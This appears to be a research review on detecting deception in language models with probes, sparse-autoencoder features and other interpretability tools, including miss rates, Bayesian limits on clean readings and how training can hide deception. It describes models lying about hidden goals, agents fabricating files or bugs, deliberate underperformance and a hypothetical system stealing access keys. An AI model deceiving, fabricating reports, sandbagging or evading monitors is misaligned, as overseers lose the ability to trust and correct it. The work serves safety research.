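Smith and colleagues argue that such scores are hard to interpret because the labels may be wrong. Many tests put a model in a fictional situation and encourage it to deceive someone, and the model may just be playing the part. Others use a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, which may have learned a reflex. A perfect detector of strategic deception might score low on that model because it correctly ignored the reflex, while a detector that caught the reflex would score high and might still miss a real strategy.

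Internal readings may help show when a model is playing a role. Gurnee and colleagues found that "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked highly in Claude's J-space just before it answered as one of 40 characters, but not when it answered as itself. This suggests that Claude represented the difference, though a model could also use a character to mislead someone.

Many researchers therefore look only for lies, without testing for intent to deceive, but they still have to show what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They trained 13 new ones that revealed their beliefs in written reasoning. One of them believed that the user was a woman. It used feminine endings when translating the user's words into French, but said it had no information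 about the user's gender when asked. Its reasoning stated that the user was a woman and that it should deny knowing this.

The researchers tested a judge that read the written reasoning, two kinds of probe, and a classifier that used the probabilities the model gave to possible answers. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing scores 0.5. When the original models were prompted to lie, the probes and the classifier had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On the models trained to lie, those scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. At 0.65, the share of lies missed and the share of honest answers wrongly flagged add up to 70%. The judge scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose beliefs showed in their reasoning.

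Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support a claim such as "we are 95% sure that this model does not believe it has this goal". They think detectors could still be useful as one auditing tool among several.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, later got much better results on the same problem in *Telling FIBS*. They used 163,016 varied transcripts to train larger probes that combine information from several layers and many tokens. In one test, two models both denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one had it. With the written reasoning removed, the probe caught 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms. In another test, probes separated a model's real hidden goal from other goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997.

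Much of the earlier failure therefore seems to be due to the detectors, not a lack of anything to detect. The result is also good evidence that lies a model was trained to tell can leave a readable trace even when the visible text doesn't reveal them. But the probes may partly be detecting that a goal is familiar to the model, which would help less with a lie about something new, such as last night's backups. Hollinsworth and colleagues also don't try to detect intentions, or reports that mislead only by omission.

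### Deception features that stayed silent

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested some features labelled "deception", which seem obvious ones to monitor. The test used a game in which one player secretly leads a faction and does best by hiding it. Each model received a made-up record of the game that ended with the other players demanding to know the model's faction. All 38 models lied at least once.

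In a Gemma model, only one of the features expected to activate during lies did so reliably, and it was labelled as secrecy in interactions. Others, such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation", stayed inactive during most of the lies. DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by turning more than 100 deception-related features up or down. The model kept lying, although the same method stopped it from mentioning bananas.

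The tests don't show whether the failure to stop the lies was due to the labels or the sparse autoencoders. The labels are a likely cause, because many of the texts they are based on may be about other people's deception. A feature that detects stories of betrayal could easily be labelled "deception" and have no role when the model itself lies. Better labelling would fix that, but it wouldn't help if the autoencoder had left the relevant computation in its reconstruction error, or had split it among hundreds of features with labels that don't suggest deception.

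The result is harder to interpret because bluffing is part of the game, so a model might lie about its faction without representing this as deceiving anyone. The samples were also small, with 2 to 30 attempts per model.

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the features' labels. In an insider-trading scenario, the overall pattern of features separated the runs in which Llama made the trade from those in which it refused. But the most useful features concerned quantities, securities regulation and the execution of trades. These features may have detected trading rather than dishonesty, so the result is weak evidence that sparse autoencoders capture deception. An inactive "deception" feature offers operators little reassurance unless they have seen it become active when the model itself lies.

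### Agents that mislead people at work

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives (2026)*, from August, tests models as customer-service agents. Each model must first correctly state what a customer is entitled to, so that a later denial is unlikely to come from ignorance. It is then told that the company would profit from denying the claim, but not told to lie. GPT-5.5 never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in slightly more than half of cases.

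The internal readings come from a separate pilot with two models, 16 short scenarios and an explicit instruction to deny the claim. The J-lens measured how strongly each model was disposed to say "yes" rather than "no" about the customer's eligibility. Readings taken at the customer's question were similar under honest and deceptive instructions, but at the start of the answer, "yes" was weaker when the models were told to lie. Inspectors looking for a conflict between a model's knowledge and its answer may therefore need to take readings before the answer starts. The paper warns that the signal doesn't directly measure belief or intention.

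*Before Agent Tells The Lie* (Li, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) studied deception that nobody had asked for or rewarded. Agents based on Qwen3-14B faced tasks that they couldn't complete as asked, for example because a download tool was missing. Some reported the problem, while others fabricated a file or a result. A detector predicted which an agent would do, using only its activations from the steps before the first one that showed which it would be. The detector's AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.90, even when it couldn't use the last seven of those steps.

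The detectors' average AUROC was 0.51 after the first step of a task, close to chance, and 0.80 after ten steps. The agents may have become disposed to fabricate only after they ran into trouble, as the data-centre system might form a plan on Friday that it didn't have on Wednesday. But the detectors may instead have missed early signs that looked different, because Li and colleagues had trained them on longer stretches of work.

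At its alarm threshold, the detector flagged 216 of 250 deceptive runs and 48 of 250 honest ones. Li and colleagues then shifted the flagged agents' activations towards the average for honest runs. This made 121 of the 216 deceptive runs honest, so the direction of the shift has some influence on behaviour. It also made 13 of the 48 honest runs deceptive, so that direction doesn't simply control honesty.

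The labels in both studies record what agents did, not what they intended. An agent that fabricates a file might mean to mislead the user, or it might have learned to produce something whenever it gets stuck. Li and colleagues therefore describe their signal as a predictor of behaviour. Operators can use such a predictor to stop false reports without knowing the intention behind them, but the predictor is weak evidence that a reading of the model would reveal a plan.

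*AgentDecept (2026)*, also from October, shows how much a probe's detection rate depends on the alarm threshold. Its probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979 on the work of Gemini agents. It caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs when the threshold let it flag 2% of neutral steps, but only 18.9% when the limit was 1%. The probe read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed Gemini's transcripts. The result therefore tests whether one model can recognise deception in another's visible behaviour, and can't show what Gemini represented.

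Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a probe that reads the agents' own activations. They told agents to pursue a hidden task alongside their official one, and after each action asked whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't requested. They then compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". The probe's AUROC was 0.987, slightly higher than the 0.977 of the strongest AI monitor that read only the agents' actions, and the probe needs far less compute to run.

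### How much did the tests miss?

| Test | Origin of the deception | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research's probe, as corrected by Cooney and colleagues | Prompted | 27% | 1% |
| Best of six detectors on Liars' Bench (Al Zami and colleagues) | Prompted or under pressure | At least 53% | 1% |
| Middle-layer probe on denials of hazardous knowledge (Al Zami and colleagues) | Under pressure | 100% | 1% of ordinary answers |
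| Best probe on liars with verified beliefs (Cooney and colleagues) | Trained in | About 70%, including false alarms | Included in the 70% |
| Probe on denials of a hidden goal (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | Trained in | 6% | 3% |
| Anthropic's audit with natural-language autoencoders | Trained in | 85% to 88% | Not comparable |
| Probe for falsification by agents (*AgentDecept*) | Under pressure | 81% or 43% | 1% or 2% |
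| Detector of future fabrication (Li and colleagues) | Spontaneous | 14% | 19% |

The lowest and highest miss rates in the table both come from probes tested on models that denied something about themselves. A miss rate therefore applies only to a particular detector, threshold and kind of deception, not to interpretability as a whole. Anthropic's auditor also had a harder task than the probes, because it had to name a motive rather than choose between two labels.

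The J-space audits aren't in the table because Gurnee and colleagues counted suspicious words rather than missed deceptions. The blackmail attempts and the Opus 4.6 cases were spontaneous in that nobody had trained those models to have the flaw, although the blackmail scenario was staged. The rules of a game prompted the lies in *The Secret Agenda*.

### Would natural deception be harder to detect?

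Model organisms may be easier to catch than a model that came to deceive people by itself. Researchers often create them with texts that describe the misbehaviour, and those texts alone were enough to put words like "secretly" into one organism's J-space. Such training can also leave traces during unrelated tasks, as when "reward" appeared during a multiplication. A model that learned to deceive during ordinary training might show neither sign.

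The need to verify beliefs adds another bias. Cooney and colleagues point out that showing what a model secretly believes is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore confirm that a model is lying only if they can detect its beliefs in at least one setting, which excludes any model that hides its beliefs everywhere. Cooney and colleagues also did not train their model organisms to evade the detectors, but a dangerous model might have learned to do so.

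Natural deception may also be easier to detect. A model organism may have learned only a reflex, while a model that pursued a secret goal in many situations would probably have to represent that goal often, giving inspectors more chances to find it. Deception may also be easier to detect in more capable models. When Cooney and colleagues prompted 31 open models to lie, all four of their detectors tended to work better on the more capable ones. But those models were lying on instruction, and every detector except the judge that read written reasoning did much worse on lies that came from training.

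The agents that fabricated results are the closest examples of natural deceivers that researchers have studied in large numbers. They hid failed tasks from users, which takes much less planning than hiding a long-term aim from people looking for it.

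## How far should a clean reading lower the probability of deception?

Tests on models known to deceive have produced miss rates from 6% to 100%, all for deceptions that researchers could produce and recognise. The data-centre operators can't simply apply one of these rates to their own system. They also have to allow for deceptions that no reading would reveal, which limit how far a clean reading should lower their estimate of the probability of deception.

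### The limit on a clean reading

Let u be the probability that a deceptive system leaves no readable trace, so that its readings look just like an honest system's. Examples are a plan that the system will form only after the reading and a deception whose individual steps are innocent. Let m be the probability that the reading misses deception in the remaining cases, and f the probability that it flags an honest system as deceptive.

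An honest system gives a clean reading with probability 1 − f. A system whose deception leaves no trace gives one equally often, and any other deceptive system gives one with probability m:

P(clean reading | honest) = 1 − f

P(clean reading | deceptive) = u × (1 − f) + (1 − u) × m

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest with odds. Here the odds are the probability that the system is deceptive divided by the probability that it is honest. After a clean reading, the operators multiply the old odds by the second line above divided by the first:

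new odds = old odds × [u + (1 − u) × m/(1 − f)]

The term after the plus sign can't be negative, so a clean reading never multiplies the odds by less than u. More readings don't lower this limit. If k readings miss independently, m/(1 − f) is raised to the power k and soon becomes tiny, but u stays the same.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the operators start with a 10% probability of deception, and that their tools miss 5% of the visible cases and raise false alarms 1% of the time:

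| Share that leaves no trace (u) | Probability of deception after one clean reading | Lowest that more clean readings can take it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | Approaches 0 |
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

When u is one half, a second reading has almost nothing left to find, because about 95% of the deception that could have survived the first reading leaves no trace. The last column is also optimistic, because repeated readings with the same tool rarely miss independently. If the tool lacks a feature for "nobody will check this" in the first reading, it will still lack it in the second.

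If the operators start with a 10% probability of deception and want a clean reading to lower it below 0.1%, u has to be under about 0.9%, however well their tools catch everything else. Nobody has measured u for any model, so the operators would have to average the values they think possible, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Suppose they are 90% confident that u is 1%, but think there is a 10% chance that it is 50%. The average is 5.9%, and 5 of those 5.9 points come from the 50% case. Operators who are only fairly sure that almost all deception is visible therefore can't draw a strong conclusion from a clean reading.

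An alarm from a tool with a large blind spot can still be good grounds for suspicion. If u is one half and the other numbers are unchanged, an alarm would raise the probability of deception from 10% to 84%, or to 37% if the false-alarm rate were 10%. Operators would therefore have good reason to investigate after an alarm, even though a clean reading would give them much less reason to relax.

### Why counting harmless features doesn't help

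Researchers have examined millions of features and found no takeover plan. A statistical rule could be used to argue from this that u is small, but the rule applies only to random draws. If n random draws contain no hits, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, because at a higher rate we would probably have found at least one. Under this rule, thirty million harmless features would mean that fewer than one feature in ten million is harmful.

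Even if those features were a random sample, finding nothing harmful in them would not be very reassuring. If a model has a billion features, as Amodei guesses, a rate of one in ten million still allows about 100 harmful ones, and a plan to copy the access keys might depend on only one that nobody has read. If there were a single harmful feature, a random 3% sample would miss it 97% of the time, so finding nothing would lower the odds that such a feature exists by only 3%.

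Readable features are a biased sample, because sparse autoencoders tend to learn common features first and the J-lens favours concepts with short names. Generalising from them to the rest of the model would be a mistake, as it would be if the operators checked the most frequently opened 3% of their files for copied keys and drew a conclusion about the other 97%.

The rule works when the draws are random. If the operators read 3,000 randomly chosen nights and find no sign of deception, they can be fairly confident that such signs appear on fewer than one night in 1,000. But this only puts an upper limit on how often visible deception happens, and doesn't show how much is invisible. Rare behaviour also takes many samples to find. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), from ARC, points out that estimating the frequency of a behaviour with probability p may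 take on the order of 1/p samples. If the system would copy the keys on one night in a million, a sample of 3,000 nights would have only a 0.3% chance of including such a night.

### What a probe can and cannot certify

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a way to describe what a tool cannot detect. Any observer, whether a person, a model or a probe, sorts situations into groups whose members it cannot tell apart. Mahran calls this sorting the observer's partition. Any conclusion drawn from the observer's observations must be the same for every situation in a group.

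Suppose that on Monday the data-centre system leaves a change out of its report because the operators already know about it, and on Tuesday it leaves one out to conceal it. Call the two situations s₁ and s₂. The system's representation of a situation s is φ(s), and a probe p turns that representation into a score. If the scores differ, the representations must differ too:

if p(φ(s₁)) ≠ p(φ(s₂)), then φ(s₁) ≠ φ(s₂)

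If a probe gives Monday and Tuesday the same score, the system may represent them identically, or it may represent a difference that the probe discards. Practical probes discard almost all the information in an activation because they reduce thousands of numbers to one score. Mahran concludes that a probe can certify that a distinction is present, but can certify that it is absent only if the probe preserves everything in the representation it reads.

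Different scores favour the inspector less than they seem to, because they show that the system represents the two nights differently, but not that the difference has anything to do with concealment. The nights might also differ in which servers were running, and the probe might respond to that.

The paper appeared only in October 2026 and has a single author, so other researchers have had little time to examine the wider theory. The result about probes is easy to check, because it rests only on the fact that a function can't give two outputs for one input. But it concerns proof, and a reading can be good evidence without being proof. Mahran also assumes that an observer either can or cannot tell two situations apart, but acknowledges that real discrimination is noisy and a matter of degree. If a probe merged only situations that hardly ever arise, u could be very small. The theory explains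 why nobody can assume u is zero, but doesn't estimate it.

### When a second tool helps

Two tools together can tell two situations apart if either can do so alone. Mahran illustrates this with 20 solutions to a problem, one for each combination of valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. A judge that reads only the final answer sorts them into ten groups, each containing one valid and one flawed solution. An observer that checks only whether the reasoning is valid sorts them into two groups. Together they can tell all 20 solutions apart, although the observer is much cruder than the judge. Adding a second judge that reads only the final answer would not separate any more solutions than the first judge does alone.

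This result doesn't fully hold for tools that make mistakes, because a second judge of final answers might catch an answer that the first misread. A second tool that draws the same distinctions as the first can therefore reduce m, but only a tool that draws a new distinction can reduce u.

The difference affects where operators should put their effort. When u was one half, repeating the same reading lowered the probability of deception only from 5.5% to 5.3%. If the operators instead add a tool that can see half of the cases the first tool could never see, and it misses 5% of those, the probability falls to about 3.1% when both readings are clean. So if the list of active words never includes roles, a crude probe for who is doing what to whom may be more useful than a better list.

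Mahran also considers a model that can control one source of evidence, such as its written reasoning. If the evaluator checks the sources against each other and the others remain accurate, the model can use that source to hide only the distinctions that every other source misses. Suppose the data-centre system reads the access keys, and a log that it can't write to records each read. The system can't credibly deny reading them, but it can still claim that it was making a routine backup, because the log looks the same for a backup and a theft. A second log showing where the keys were sent would remove that option, but a longer explanation from the system would not.

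An interpretability probe can be one of these independent sources, but only to the extent that the model can't shape the activations the probe measures.

### What the unreadable part can do alone

Operators could reduce their estimate of u by showing that the unreadable part can't carry out a deception without help from the readable part. The J-space experiments found something similar for factual questions. Changing the rest of the activation rarely changed the answer when researchers held the relevant J-space values fixed. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an even clearer result for a simpler task, in which Claude thought of an item in a category, such as a sport, and the researchers tried to replace it with another before Claude named it. Swapping only the J-space part put the new item among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials,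 compared with 5% for swapping only the rest. The 5% fell to zero when the researchers also kept the new item from entering the J-space.

This task is about as favourable to the J-lens as possible, because the lens was designed to find what a model is ready to say. To learn about deception, researchers could run copies of the data-centre system on tasks that require misleading a simulated operator, suppress the readable concepts, and count how often the copies still succeed. If they chose 300 tasks at random and no copy succeeded, they could be 95% confident that the unreadable part is enough for fewer than about 1% of such tasks. They would also have to check that the copies could still do honest tasks of similar difficulty, because a damaged copy would fail too.

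Such a test would cover only the kinds of task that researchers had thought of, and it would show only that deception needs the readable part. But u also includes deceptions that use readable concepts in a way nobody can distinguish from honest work. For example, if every theft of the keys needed the concept "access key", the suppression test would give a perfect result, but an inspector might still be unable to tell a theft from a backup.

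Another approach is to disturb the model without knowing what to look for. Mahran discusses an experiment by Tice and colleagues, who instructed models to underperform on tests and then added random noise to their weights. Noise normally makes a model that is doing its best perform worse, but here the scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and test. Tice and colleagues think the noise probably disrupted the underperformance before it did much damage to the model's underlying abilities.

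Adding noise alters the model, so this method can reveal things that observing the original model can't. It works for hidden abilities because researchers can see the score rise. A hidden plan has no such score, so the operators would need to know what the system would do differently if the noise disrupted its concealment. They could look for changes that appear in the morning report only when noise is added, but noise might also make the system report changes that never happened.

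### Bounds on parts that nobody can read

A mathematical guarantee could limit the influence of the unreadable part without anyone having to read it. Suppose researchers could prove that the data-centre system can't send the access keys to an unapproved account, whatever happens inside it. The operators then wouldn't need to know whether it planned to.

Compact proofs are a step in this direction. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method, researchers write a program that takes a model's weights and an explanation of how the model works, and returns a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy. Running the model on every possible input would give the same guarantee, but that usually takes far too much computation. With a good explanation, they can skip most of it. They have to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out, so a poor explanation produces a weak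 guarantee. A clean reading involves no such assumption and gives no information about what the tools left out.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) used explanations of how models work to prove guarantees about their performance. The models were single-layer transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. Better understanding made the proofs shorter, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. The main obstacle was that small errors accumulated and had no usable structure for simplifying them. The study covered only toy models that lacked some standard components of a language model.

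Small errors can add up to rule out a worst-case guarantee. Suppose the explanation of a model leaves out 1,000 small influences on a decision, each of which can push it by up to 0.01 in either direction, and a total push of 2 would change the outcome. In the worst case they all push the same way, for a total of 10, so the researchers can't guarantee the outcome. If the influences are unrelated, they mostly cancel out, and the typical total is at most about 0.3, well below 2.

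ARC's alternative is to use the second kind of estimate. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), ARC researchers propose "heuristic arguments", which treat quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think they are connected, then revise the estimate. These arguments give less certainty than a proof, but they may be possible for much larger networks. One aim is to estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in a sample. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* adds that such arguments could apply to networks with no compact explanation that people could understand. If this worked, researchers could quantify the unreadable part's influence without translating it.

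The most concrete progress so far is on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies how to estimate the average output of a simple layered network with random weights over random inputs. Researchers would normally run the network many times and average the results. Their method instead starts with a mathematical description of the inputs and calculates approximately how each layer changes it. The description includes averages, how much pairs of values vary together, and corrections for how far the values depart from a bell curve.

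On networks with two hidden layers, each 256 units wide, the best versions of this method had an average squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling did for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling, though Wu and colleagues expect it to outperform sampling on wider networks.

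The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. With enough compute for about 5,700 samples, sampling gives almost no information about an event with a probability below one in 5,700, and guessing zero would be more accurate on average. Wu and colleagues used a similar amount of compute and kept their typical error under 30% for events 100 times rarer than that. They hope developers could eventually use such estimates in training to teach a model to avoid a catastrophe that never occurs in its training data.

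That work is still far from applying to the data-centre system. The mathematics relies on random weights having no hidden organisation, and training organises them. Wu and colleagues call trained networks and networks chosen by an adversary key challenges, and think both will probably require information about how the weights were produced. Their approach also requires a formal description of the inputs and of the event, and nobody has a formula for "the operators are misinformed".

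Deception is also a hard case for the presumption of independence. In the earlier example, twelve small requests together gave an automated account control of the backup power. An estimator that treated the requests as unrelated would badly underestimate the danger, because they were dangerous only in combination. It would have to detect the connection between them, and such connections are most likely when a system chooses requests for their combined effect. None of these methods can yet reduce u for a commercial language model.

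### How training changes what a reading means

Any estimate of m or u applies to a particular version of a model, because further training can change either value. Training can even teach a model to defeat readings. If operators see fewer alarms after safety training, they might conclude that the model has become more honest when it has only become harder to read.

Suppose, again for illustration, that the system starts with a 5% probability of visible deception and a 5% probability of deception that leaves no trace. After training, the probability of visible deception is only 1%. The other 4 percentage points may have become honesty, or they may have become invisible deception:

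| | Before training | Training removes the deception | Training hides the deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible deception | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Deception with no trace | 5% | 5% | 9% |
| Chance that a reading raises an alarm | 5.7% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Probability of deception after a clean reading | 5.5% | 5.1% | 9.1% |

The alarms become equally rare in both cases, so the readings can't show which one has happened. Even successful training here does little to lower the probability of deception after a clean reading, because it mostly removes cases that the reading would have caught. The operators need evidence that doesn't come from the tool, such as a record of what the system did.

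In Anthropic's experiments with counterfactual reflection training, a change in the readings came with a change in behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that if Claude thinks silently with representations of what it might say, training it to say something different when interrupted should also change what it thinks when it isn't interrupted.

Researchers took 10,000 tasks from the environments used to train Claude, had Claude Haiku 4.5 work on each one, and stopped it at a random point. They then asked it a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To produce good answers, they showed the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the values the company wants Claude to have. They removed the principles from the final examples and trained the model only on its own reflections. The training examples didn't demonstrate how to behave in the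 original task.

Neither test included a request to reflect. The first used 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had fabricated one by altering the code. The model had to write a progress summary as that agent, and an AI grader scored its dishonesty from 0, for an open admission, to 1, for presenting the fabricated bug as real. Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. The second test gave the model 100 professional roles with hidden instructions to mislead, such as exaggerating a client's legal risk to increase fees. The average deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, mostly because the model more often refused and told the user about the instruction.

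Words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" also became more common in the J-space before the model answered. To find out whether they mattered, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-lens directions for a list of such words:

| Test | Untrained model | Untrained, words suppressed | Trained model | Trained, words suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

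On the first test, suppressing the words undid nearly all of the improvement. On the second, it undid only a little over half and also made the untrained model worse, so part of the change must depend on other words or on something the lens doesn't show.

These results are good evidence that the training changed how the model decides what to say, and didn't just put reassuring words where an inspector would look. The graders saw only the model's answers, so their scores are independent of the J-lens. But they could penalise only dishonesty they could detect from the text and what they knew about each scenario. If the data-centre operators used this training, they would also have to remeasure their detectors' error rates, because "honest" might now appear in the J-space whenever the system writes a report. That would affect any detector that treated the word as a sign of concealment or as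 proof of good faith.

The danger is greater when developers reward a model for clean readings. If a grader lowers a model's score for writing about cheating in its chain of thought, the model can improve its score by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about it. OpenAI therefore has a policy against letting automated graders judge the chain of thought when it trains its reasoning models.

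The policy has been hard to follow perfectly. OpenAI found that graders had accidentally seen chains of thought during some of the training of recent models. It investigated and presented evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor. Redwood Research, in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Redwood is a separate AI safety organisation, though OpenAI staff contributed to the discussion behind its review.

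Keeping graders from seeing the chain of thought removes one pressure on a model to hide things there, but written reasoning could still become less useful for catching misbehaviour for other reasons. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, OpenAI reports a concern that this could happen through changes to training methods or data, or through making models larger. The company now evaluates this during training as well as before release, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Repeated evaluation can catch a decline that a single test before release would reveal too late, provided it includes misbehaviour that researchers can confirm without relying on the written reasoning.

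OpenAI has also agreed to outside assessments. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that a team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months inside the company. Apollo will test the claim, among others, that the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert safeguards would be detectable, which amounts to a claim that u is small for that kind of misbehaviour. It will also examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert safeguards. It has not yet published results.
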